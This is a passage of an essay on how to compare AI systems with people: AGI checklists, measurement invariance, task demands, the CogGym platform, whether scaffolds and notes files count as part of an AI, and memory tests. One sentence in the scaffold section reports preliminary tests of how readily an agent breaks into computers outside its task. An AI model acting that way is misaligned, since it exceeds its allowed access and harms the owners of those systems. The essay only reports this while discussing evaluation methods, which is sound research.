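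The two lists have the same number of headings but overlap less than that suggests. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points from general knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but Burnell and colleagues count none of these as a faculty, and they treat world knowledge as part of memory. Their list gives attention, metacognition and social cognition a heading each, while Hendrycks and colleagues put what they have on these subjects under various other abilities. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware, but they still want testers to measure it.

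In their protocol, testers first give the system a variety of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they report the share of these adults that the system outperforms in each faculty. This is a better human standard than a collection of pass marks because it specifies the comparison group and requires testing it.

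So far the framework is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems, and they say good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When Google announced the framework in the blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI*, it invited outsiders to design tests for five of the abilities.

One of the hypothetical systems scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Few people would do so, although half of people score above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities are positively correlated, however, and if scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the figure would be about one person in eleven. If the same people take all the tests, researchers can easily count how many of them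 have a profile as good as the system's. That number would be worth publishing beside the ten percentiles in any claim about "human-level" AI.

### Whether one test measures the same thing in both

Both lists come from research on people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop using human tests to measure human traits in AI, and develop tests for AI instead. They compare the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. One of them, Olawale Salaudeen, also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

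Before anyone compares people and machines on a trait, they say, someone must check for measurement invariance. Suppose we give arithmetic problems, written in English, to native speakers and to recent immigrants. If immigrants score lower than native speakers who are equally good at arithmetic, the test is partly measuring English, and we cannot use it to compare the two groups' arithmetic. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to:

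F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here F is the distribution of the scores X, y is a level of the ability ξ, and g is the group. Nobody can observe ξ directly, so researchers fit the factor equation to each group separately and compare the values of α and λ. If these values differ by more than chance would explain, either the test is flawed or the ability itself differs between the two groups in kind.

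Digit span is a good example of how this choice can go wrong. A person sees or hears a row of digits and then repeats it, which tests how much she can hold in mind. A language model has the digits in its context window throughout. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with published human results on 13 psychological tasks. The models repeated 75% of nine-digit rows correctly, and people 33%. When the task was to repeat just three digits backwards, people got 96% right and the models 61%. It makes no sense to say that the models have more or less memory than people, because for the models the task is apparently about copying and reordering text.

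Haznitrama and colleagues found something similar with a game in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should not reopen a box without reason. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so forgetting caused most of their errors. The models always had the record, but several still scored near zero on the hardest picture version. On one version, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the picture. It evidently had trouble reading the picture or using what it showed, so treating its low score as a measure of "working memory" would have been misleading.

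The headings themselves may not carry over either. Researchers have tested this by running factor analysis on models instead of people.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one such study, in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac expected models' scores to sort into several CHC factors, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They instead found one factor behind every benchmark, and another that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Model size could explain such a factor without general intelligence, because larger models tend to do better at everything. In the data of Hou and colleagues, the main component of the scores correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size.

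Hou and colleagues also sorted their 13 tasks into five groups by human ability, such as working memory or cognitive control. If these groups applied to models, a model's scores on the other tasks in a group should help predict its score on the remaining one. Using those scores reduced the prediction error by only 3%, which could be chance, and about 15% of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. Simulations suggest that this comparison with other groupings would usually have detected groups as distinct as those in people. But a direct comparison with 345 people on five of the tasks was inconclusive, and the models tested did not include the leading commercial ones. The results are evidence against assuming that the human groups apply to models, but they don't yet rule it out.

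The failure is clearer for personality questionnaires. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared the answers of people and three models and concluded that the questionnaires do not measure similar traits in both. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. These findings matter less for ability tests, which have right answers, so a model cannot pass them by agreeing with everything.

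### The list as a checklist

Defenders of the lists can reply that the lists are checklists of tasks, not theories of how machine minds work. A firm hiring a bookkeeper may check that she can reconcile accounts and write a polite reminder, and need not care whether the two skills share a factor. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks and decline to treat Raven's matrices as a strong sign of a machine's overall intelligence. Burnell and colleagues say their list concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. If the claim is only that a system can recall a story two days later, asking it to do so is a fair test, whatever the factor structure.

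Some items make sense only as parts of a checklist. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues ask how many fingers are on a hand in a picture. Nearly every adult would get this right, so the question is useless for comparing adults and factor analysis would not have found it, but it is still worth asking a model. Three more points are for generating images and videos, which people can hardly do without tools.

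This reply seems right to the extent that people stick to it, but it limits what they can conclude. A person's good score on Raven's matrices is evidence about how they would do on many untested tasks, because human abilities correlate in known ways. For a machine, someone would have to establish those correlations first. Hendrycks and colleagues do not always stick to the reply. They say they are investigating whether AI systems have the same underlying abilities as people, and that current systems have "critical deficits in foundational cognitive machinery". A list of passes and failures cannot establish that claim about mechanism. GPT-5's zero for memory storage means that, in a new session with external tools switched off, it passed none of the tests of recalling what testers had told or shown it before. Those tests do not show whether it would have passed with a notes file.

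## Giving people and machines a comparable test

Anyone who concludes from GPT-5's score of zero that it cannot store memories assumes that the test conditions did not cause the failure. Every comparison of human and machine scores depends on a similar assumption, and researchers have made mistakes in both directions.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone shows on a particular test. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions also fit machines. A student may perform well without the competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because they panic.

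In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) summarizes him as arguing that scores may not reflect underlying ability, because testers administer tasks differently to people and machines. Millière and Rathkopf add that researchers tend to apply the distinction only to a model's successes, looking for a trick when it succeeds but concluding that it lacks the ability when it fails.

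### The nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", one subject and verb ("man" and "holds") sit inside another pair ("keys" and "are"). A reader has to remember that "keys" is plural while matching "holds" to "man", and the plural "cabinets" just before "holds" makes that match harder. Many linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting as a hallmark of human language.

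Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested 61 Italian psychology students, who took part for course credit. Each student read 540 sentences on a screen, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. The researchers told the students beforehand what kinds of mistake to expect. Each of the two sessions began with 40 practice sentences, and after every sentence the screen showed whether the student had answered correctly.

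The same researchers tested an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, trained on 80 million tokens of Italian Wikipedia. It received no instructions or practice. They fed it each sentence up to the verb and counted its answer as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. On the hardest item, the inner verb of a long nested sentence, the network did worse than chance, while the students did only marginally better than chance (p = 0.028).

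*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) repeated the model test in English with four sizes of GPT-2, an early model with the transformer design that most language models now use. When the inner subject and verb were adjacent, as in "the man holds", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. Putting three words between them, such as "near the cabinets", pushed all four models below chance in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. The researchers concluded that transformers fall short at recursive processing. Their evidence about people came from the Italian students.

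Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the students had received instructions and training while the models had received neither. Lappin (2026) describes Lampinen's retest in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. Lampinen used two versions of the Chinchilla model, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights), and put two or eight example sentences in the prompt. The two-example prompt contained less information than the students' instructions. With two examples, the small model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The large model did better than people on almost every structure, and both models improved further with eight examples.

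Chinchilla is a stronger model than GPT-2, so the retest changed the model as well as the prompt. But size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because GPT-3, which is larger than Chinchilla, also failed to beat chance on the hard condition without examples (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). One could also object that the examples taught the models the skill instead of revealing it, but the same could be true of the students' practice. Lampinen reanalysed the students' answers and found that even after training, they were near chance on the first few difficult sentences they saw.

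The students and the models were also scored differently. The students' error rate was the share of mistakes they missed, so a student who marked every sentence as wrong would have had a perfect score. The models had to choose between two verb forms, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. "Above chance" therefore did not mean quite the same thing for the two groups.

All these models are now old. Lappin cites a 2025 argument by Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen that current models generally surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to a large amount of earlier text. The case is still useful because the original comparison looked careful, and its main flaw was in something researchers seldom describe as part of the test.

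### Demands that hide an ability

Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that adults name, long before they can say the words. A test that required speech would miss what they understand. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) call such a requirement a task demand, meaning a challenge in a test that is unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. They took the idea from research on children and applied it to 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

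They tested each ability in two ways, one with high demands and one with low demands. For grammar, they either showed a model two sentences and asked it to answer "1" or "2" for the more correct one, or compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. For word prediction, they either asked for the next word or read off its probability. For number patterns and trick questions, they either had the model write an answer or compared the probabilities of listed answers.

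Models generally did better with the low-demand method, and the gap was smaller in larger models. The narrowing was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and number patterns, but not for the trick questions, where larger models were strongly biased toward the tempting wrong answer. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and the low-demand method showed better performance earlier on the two abilities they tracked.

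A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose two models both know which sentence is grammatical 90% of the time. The small one understands the question half the time and otherwise guesses, while the large one understands it 95% of the time. Their scores will be

small: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

large: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88

It looks as if the larger model knows more grammar, though the whole difference comes from understanding the question.

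Some linguists object to testing language models by the probabilities they assign to sentences, because nobody can do the same with a person. In one such dispute, recounted by Millière, Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 directly whether sentences were correct, and found low accuracy and a bias towards "yes". When Hu and others compared the probabilities of paired sentences instead, language models scored at or near the maximum on most of the same material. The exception was nested sentences, on which people are also near chance. The objection seems right about comparing scores, since the people and the models did different tasks, but the probabilities are still good evidence of what a model has learned. Asking people to choose between the same two sentences would make the tasks more alike.

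Hu and Frank used models from 2024 or earlier that had not been trained to follow instructions. A current model is unlikely to misunderstand a question about which sentence is better. It more often has trouble with other parts of a test. GPT-5, for example, did badly at searching boxes until text accompanied the picture.

### Errors against machines and in their favor

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing ability. A model that has the ability may still fail because of task demands. It may also fail because its computation is limited, since the same model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it can write out more intermediate steps. Interference inside the network can also cause failure. In one experiment, a small network had already formed a general method for a type of arithmetic,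 but answers it had memorized earlier lowered its score until further training removed them.

It isn't always clear whether a task's demand is separate from the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. People must count too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet as they do.

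This kind of defence can excuse any failure if a model's supporters look for a side demand only after the model fails. They should name the demand beforehand and predict how the model will perform without it. If counting was the problem, a model with a counting tool should solve the shuffled puzzles, and a model without one should also fail at counting tasks that involve no analogy.

Millière and Rathkopf call the other error "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine lacks an ability if it solves the task differently from people. A network might add numbers by a method no person uses and still add correctly, including numbers it has never seen. They would not credit a table of memorized sums with the ability to add, because it fails on new cases. One objection is that people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf answer that human abilities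 are a good place to start looking but should not be a requirement.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" to mean judging other minds by human standards while exaggerating how well people meet those standards. The nested sentences are a good example, since the students scored barely above chance on the hardest ones.

Testers can also overestimate a model because of contamination, which occurs when test items, or close copies, were in the training data. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did as well as nine-year-olds on a classic test of whether someone understands that another person holds a false belief. Millière (2024) recounts in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* that Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that kept the same reasoning, and that the model failed. As with the shuffled alphabet, the conclusion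 depends on whether the new version added a demand of its own.

A system may also use a shortcut. In "The keys are on the table", matching the verb to the nearest noun gives the right answer without any grasp of the sentence's structure. Researchers therefore insert a misleading noun, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". In 2018, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues also replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical form, so that meaning could not help. Their older networks became only slightly less accurate, which is fairly good evidence that they had learned some grammar.

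Another risk is that readers easily attribute human traits to anything that writes fluently. If a model writes "I was too nervous to concentrate", that is very weak evidence that nerves affected its score, because the sentence is common in human writing. Millière recommends new test items, several tasks for each ability, repeated answers to each item and suitable control conditions.

### One file for both tests

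Matching the conditions by hand is slow, and details can change when researchers turn an experiment into a prompt. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a platform that generates the human task and the prompt from the same file, which contains the instructions, the material and the permitted answers. In one example, a ball hits a switch and a machine turns on, and the participant rates from 0 to 100 how much the ball caused this. People see a web page with a slider, while models receive the same text and scale and reply with a number.

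An AI agent drafts each file, and a researcher checks it against the original experiment and asks for corrections. Each file takes about an hour. The team also asked the original authors to check the conversions. The collection has 258 experiments from 100 papers, mainly on everyday reasoning about objects, causes, other people and morality. Wu and colleagues tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, so GPT-6 Astra was not among them, and ran each model ten times on every item.

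Their main measure, R², is the square of the correlation between people's average answers and the model's:

R² = [Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄)]² / [Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

Here hᵢ is people's average answer to item i, mᵢ is the model's average over its runs, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all items. For multiple-choice questions, each option has two values, the share of people who chose it and the share of runs that did. The researchers calculate R² for each type of answer in an experiment, average these values within the experiment, and then average the results across experiments.

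R² compares the patterns in two sets of averages and ignores their levels. If people average 20, 50 and 80 on three items and a model averages 40, 50 and 60, R² is 1, even though the model's answers are much less extreme. Wu and colleagues therefore also compare the full spread of answers.

To measure how well people agree with each other, the researchers randomly split the participants in each experiment in half and correlated the two halves' averages, repeating this 100 times. Half a sample gives a noisier average than a full one, so they corrected the correlation r to 2r/(1 + r) before squaring it. This split-half reliability is the human figure in the table.

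| Material | Best model, all experiments | Best model, experiments suited to the human measure | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

Random answers would score between 0.03 and 0.07. The middle column is the fairer comparison, because it covers only the 179 experiments with enough individual human answers, and the human figures come from 172 of these. Using this column makes little difference for text but nearly halves the best result for video.

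The human figures are also a demanding standard because they measure how well one group's average predicts another's, and a single person would usually predict the group less well. When Wu and colleagues reran 15 of the experiments with new participants, the new averages matched the old ones with an R² of 0.84, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them with an R² of 0.62. In three of the 15, Gemini matched the original participants better than the new participants did. Overall, though, noise in the human data cannot explain most of the gap between Gemini and people.

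Contamination does not seem to explain the results either. Gemini gave the exact title of the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments when asked to identify it from the materials alone. But the accuracy of its title guesses was not significantly related to how closely its answers matched people's.

### Why low resemblance is not low ability

Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which are as accurate as people, from human-like ones, which also share people's errors, doubts and range of opinion. CogGym measures how human-like a system is. Most of its questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no agreed right answer, so a low R² on them does not show that a model got them wrong.

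Two of its items show the difference between an unusual answer and a wrong one. In one, participants see the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judge whether 41 is likely to come next. Only 18% of the 11 people said yes, while Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 said yes every time because all the numbers were odd, which is a reasonable answer. In the other, participants identify an object under a cloth. Of 29 people, 97% recognized a bicycle, but Gemini and GPT-5.2 wrongly chose a table in every run. Both items count as disagreement with people, and we can tell them apart only by looking at the questions.

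A model might also differ from people because it reasons better, but Wu and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy. In those, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini averaged 0.73. The difference was not statistically significant, but 11 experiments are too few to show that people and Gemini are equally accurate. Gemini also tended to resemble people more in experiments where it was more accurate relative to them.

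A benchmark's answer key can't replace data on how people answer, because the two often differ. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people items from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social support. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On the social support items they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that scored 100% on those items would be following the labels, so its score would be weak evidence about whether it judges support as people do.

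### A checklist for the comparison

| Item | What to match or report |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The same goal, rules and examples for people and models |
| Practice | The number of practice items and any feedback; results on first attempts as well as later ones |
| Time | Time limits for people; for models, how much reasoning they may do and whether they keep it between turns, which matters greatly in game tests |
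| Incentives | Pay or course credit, any bonus for accuracy, and whether both know how the tester scores answers |
| Answer format | The same kind of response from both, with the same score for guessing |
| Who the people were | Their number, recruitment, language, education and experience of the task |
| Human variation | The full spread of answers or scores, and the share of people who did better than the model |

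Comparing human and machine variation needs particular care, because running one model ten times is not equivalent to testing ten people. In CogGym, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much across repeated runs as people's answers did, and Claude Opus's varied only 10% as much. Wu and colleagues therefore asked the models to predict the spread of human answers. This measures how well a model predicts a population's answers, not how much its own answers vary.

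Some conditions cannot be made equal, and even equal conditions do not guarantee measurement invariance. Testers who are unsure whether a difference in conditions matters can vary it, for example by testing the model with and without examples and people before and after practice. Lampinen could reanalyze the students' results because the researchers had kept each person's answers in order, which an average score would have hidden.

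## Deciding whether added software counts

Once the instructions, practice and scoring match, the tester still has to decide which software to leave on. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 with external tools off and scored it zero for memory storage. People disagree about whether it would deserve credit for passing with a notes file.

### Four things "the AI" can mean

Suppose someone at the firm says of the AI, "On Friday it follows what the client said on Monday." Whether this is true depends on what "it" refers to.

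| What "the AI" means | What it includes | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | The weights and whatever is in the prompt | Not in a new session |
| Model with general-purpose tools | Also files, search and a way to run code, none of them made for this job | Yes, if it saved a note and opens it |
| Commercial product | The model, scaffold and settings that a company happens to be running | Yes for customers with memory switched on, until the company changes something |
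| System built for one task | Also rules and templates that people wrote for this job | Yes, even with a weak model, if staff enter each client's wishes in a form and a template puts the price first |

A system built around a model may have an ability that the model alone lacks. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which models failed to coordinate until they were given explicit steps for reasoning and checking. Whether to count added software also matters for claims about safety. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary tests in which OpenAI measured how readily an agent breaks into computers outside its task. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with a product's scaffold and standing instructions. A warning that "this AI breaks into other people's computers" could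 therefore be fair about the research set-up but misleading about the product.

### The case against crediting the software

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of using a system's strengths to compensate for severe weaknesses. For instance, developers put an entire codebase into a long context window because the model cannot store memories. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. Developers also connect models to search tools because models invent facts. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this hides two weaknesses: the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no updatable store of its own experiences.

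If long contexts do fail after a few weeks, a test that lasts a few weeks will reveal it. But Hendrycks and colleagues also seem to think that using a workaround that never failed would still not count as having the ability. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review that credits external aids with many of the largest gains in reliability, gives the example of a shopping list. The list changes the shopper's task from remembering ten items to reading them, without enlarging her memory.

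Another worry is that a scaffold may contain its builders' intelligence. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose goals the player has to work out, allows no scaffold for its official scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the benchmark should measure the AI system, not the human intelligence that went into preparing it for these games. This is a strong reason to exclude a scaffold that contains strategies for the games, but a much weaker reason to exclude an empty notes file.

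### The case against switching tools off

Critics of the no-tools rule ask why some workarounds count and others don't. GPT-5 took the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues in a mode that sometimes writes out intermediate steps before answering. That mode also uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in reasoning, yet nobody switched it off. High cost can't disqualify an aid either, because training a model is also very expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, but that module would also be an added part.

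Even the bare model needs some ordinary software to produce more than one token, and nobody judges it on a single token.

The critics object more broadly that the rule assumes a mind is a single component. An AI could be made of four programs that are each stupid alone but together think as well as a person, and a test that lets only one of them run would fail that AI. The objection seems right about the verdict, since GPT-5's score of zero doesn't mean that every system containing GPT-5 has amnesia. But the method seems sound, because switching a part off is the normal way to find out what it contributes.

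### Otto's notebook

People also use aids, and in *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that some of these aids are part of the user's mind. They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including 200 to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players therefore often turn a shape just to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers ask us to imagine a brain implant that does the same job as the button. We would count the implant's work as thinking, so they see no reason to treat the button differently. Under their parity principle, if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

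Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who is healthy, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, and that Otto believed it before he looked it up, because he uses his notebook as she uses her memory. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would walk there instead, even if his brain were exactly the same.

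In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers answer several objections. Someone could take Otto's notebook away, but a surgeon or too much drink could interfere with Inga's memory. A notebook is slower than memory, but someone with a slow memory would still have beliefs. Looking at a page feels different from remembering, but they think that feeling shouldn't decide what someone believes. They have more sympathy for the idea that real thinking needs a package of abilities we can take anywhere. They grant that this package "is of interest in its own right", but argue that an aid that is always at hand is part of it.

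*Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) recounts a harder objection from Adams and Aizawa: the connection between a person and an aid, no matter how fast and reliable, cannot show that the aid is part of the person's thinking rather than an input to it. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing an aid makes the whole system less capable, just as removing part of the brain would. But cutting off a person's oxygen would also make the system less capable, even though oxygen is not part of the person's mind.

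### Whether an agent's notes file qualifies

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's use of his notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when its information is relevant, he can easily get at that information, he trusts the information automatically, and he consciously accepted it at some point in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether conscious acceptance is necessary.

If the scaffold puts the notes file into every prompt, the file is at least as constant and accessible as Otto's notebook. It is less certain that the model trusts the file, because it may still write a long letter when the client's wish for a short one is in the prompt. No one knows whether the model ever consciously accepted the note.

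If the model has to request the file, whether the file counts as part of its memory depends largely on how often the model does so. Khan and Lipizzi tested agents on planning a trip, with a store that took about a ten-thousandth of a second to search. The agents saved up to 17 items but searched the store only once per run. In the basic version, every fact they failed to recall was in the store, but their one search had missed it. We would hesitate to say that Otto remembers an address he wrote down if he seldom opens the notebook. Khan and Lipizzi accordingly claim "extended working memory" only for another design, in which the scaffold checks the store before every action. *The Library Theorem* (2026) likewise treats a model with an indexed file system as a different cognitive system from the model alone, provided it consults the files.

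A tester can count how often an agent consults its notes when they are relevant and how often it then acts on them. Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail their conditions for most users, so their argument may support crediting a notes file but not a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to credit neither.

### Tests that both sides can use

Researchers can test added software without first deciding what a mind is. The most useful thing to find out is how much of the task the software's builders solved in advance.

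Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service, page by page, and removes duplicates. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold handled the retries, paging and duplicate removal, which left the models almost nothing to decide. The scoring also checked only the form of the answer, so invented records scored as high as real ones. When the researchers left the decisions to the models and checked the content of the records, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 down to zero.

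Their rule is that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model makes the decisions that the claim is about. Otherwise, the tester should either hand those decisions to the model or describe the score as the whole system's. A tester can easily check who makes the decisions by replacing the model with a simple script. But removing software can also add new demands to the task. One of the models that scored zero had collected about 83% of the records when the scaffold handled the paging and wrote the file. Without that help, it handed in an empty file, which is weak evidence about its ability to deal with an unreliable service.

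If an aid does more than store its builders' answers, it should also help on tasks the builders never saw. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models write and revise their own scaffolds, so people had much less opportunity to supply solutions. Gains were larger on the games used for development than on new ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested scaffolds that collect notes and programs while solving abstract puzzles. None helped measurably on new puzzles, even though those puzzles used the same library of 160 basic operations. One model that had no practice with the scaffold solved 18 of 100 new puzzles with it, compared with 31 in a plain loop without memory. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends checking whether an improvement carries over to other models as well as other tasks.

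Cost matters because a scaffold may improve a model's score simply by giving it more attempts. *Doc2Harness* (2026) raises this problem for studies in which a model revises a scaffold, since extra search during the test could explain the gains. A fair comparison gives the unaided model the same budget. But better scaffolds do not always cost more. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 100 software repair tasks with three scaffolds. Moving from the plainest scaffold to the fullest raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 55.0% to 63.5% and cut the cost from $34 to $23. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 gained more, from 52.5% to 65.5%, but its cost rose from $13 to $21.

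Short tests can favor the wrong aid. Khan and Lipizzi's trip involved only five facts, and agents recalled them all when told to repeat them in every reply. Repetition costs more as the conversation and the number of facts grow, and by the 25th turn an improved version of the store cost less for every model. An aid meant for a month's work therefore needs to be tested over several periods, perhaps a day, a week and a month. These tests would also check the prediction that long contexts cannot support weeks of work.

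### People and models, with and without the aid

To find out whether people would benefit equally, we need a two-by-two design, in which people and machines both take the test with and without the aid. Suppose the task is to recall 100 client preferences after a month, and the aid is a notes file that each participant writes for itself. These scores are invented:

| | Without notes | With notes | Gain |
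|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 84 | 24 |
| Machine | 20 | 68 | 48 |

The share of the gap that the aid closes is

share closed = (aided machine − unaided machine) / (human − unaided machine)

If the human score comes from people working from memory, the aid closes (68 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 120% of the gap, which puts the machine 8 points ahead. The aid closes only (68 − 20) / (84 − 20) = 75% of the gap if the people have notes, and the machine is still 16 points behind.

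The right human score depends on the claim. If the claim is that the assistant can do a clerk's job, its score should be compared with the human score with notebooks, 84, because clerks have notebooks. If the claim is that the assistant with its notes can match what people keep in their heads, the right score is the human score from memory alone, 60. If the claim is that people have a memory the bare model lacks, that 60 should be compared with the bare model's 20, and the machine's score with notes is irrelevant.

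The gains are also worth comparing. The notes help the machine twice as much as they help people, which suggests that they supply something people already partly have. Suppose instead that the machine had gained only 24 points, as people did, and reached 44. The notes would have made the task easier for everyone, and the machine would still be 40 points behind. Yet the formula would give 60% of the gap as closed if it used people's scores from memory. Anyone who publishes the share closed should therefore publish all four scores.

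Even then, people may gain less only because they start closer to full marks. Luck can also change the share a lot when the unaided scores are close. If the machine had scored 58 without notes, two lucky answers would appear to close the entire gap with people working from memory.

### What a report must disclose

Many published scores are listed with only the model's name. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a software engineering test on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with one scaffold and 55.4% with another. In their own experiment, a different model came first with each of the three scaffolds, though one led by only half a point. They conclude that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model. Their experiment probably exaggerates the scaffold's relative importance, because they chose models with nearly equal scores on a public ranking and scaffolds that ranged from minimal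 to elaborate. *Doc2Harness* cites another comparison in which changing the scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and changing the model shifted them by 29.4.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that a ranking of models has to isolate what the model contributes, though they agree that separating the parts is artificial for customers, who use the whole system. They want every score to come with a card that describes the scaffold. The card would list the time and step limits, the tools, how the scaffold selects and shortens the context, when it retries or stops, what it records, how it checks answers, and what it may do without human approval. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* also proposes recording any changes to the scaffold during the run.

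A comparison with people should also state the task knowledge that the builders supplied, the total cost, and the aids that the people had. For the firm's assistant, an adequate report with invented results might read: "We tested one fixed version of the model. The scaffold loaded a notes file, which began empty, into every prompt. Nobody edited the notes, and the model had one attempt at each letter. It needed 12 corrections in its fourth week, while new employees who kept their own notes needed 15. The assistant cost $40 to run." A reader who thinks a notes file should not count could see that this result is not about the bare model, and could ask for the number of corrections with the file deleted.

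## Testing for persistent memory

Persistent memory is information or skill gained in one episode that remains usable in later ones. The claim that AI "has no memory" can mean that an assistant cannot repeat what a client said last week, cannot say when she said it, keeps following an instruction she has withdrawn, or is no better at its job after a year of work. A system can fail in some of these ways but not others, so each needs its own test. Evidence that a notes file helps with one may not persuade someone who meant another.

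### Kinds of memory and what happens to them

Psychologists sort memory by what it holds, and builders of AI agents have borrowed their names for the kinds.

| Kind | Example in people | Nearest machine counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Holding a phone number in mind while dialling | The context window | The window holds thousands of words exactly, and they do not fade |
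| Episodic | Remembering Monday's call with the client | A searchable log of past sessions | People rebuild an event each time they recall it, while a log returns the same text |
| Semantic | Knowing that Paris is in France | The weights, for facts from training; a file, for later facts | A new fact in the file does not change the weights |
| Procedural | Knowing how to type | Saved instructions or program code | People improve with practice and often cannot put the skill into words |

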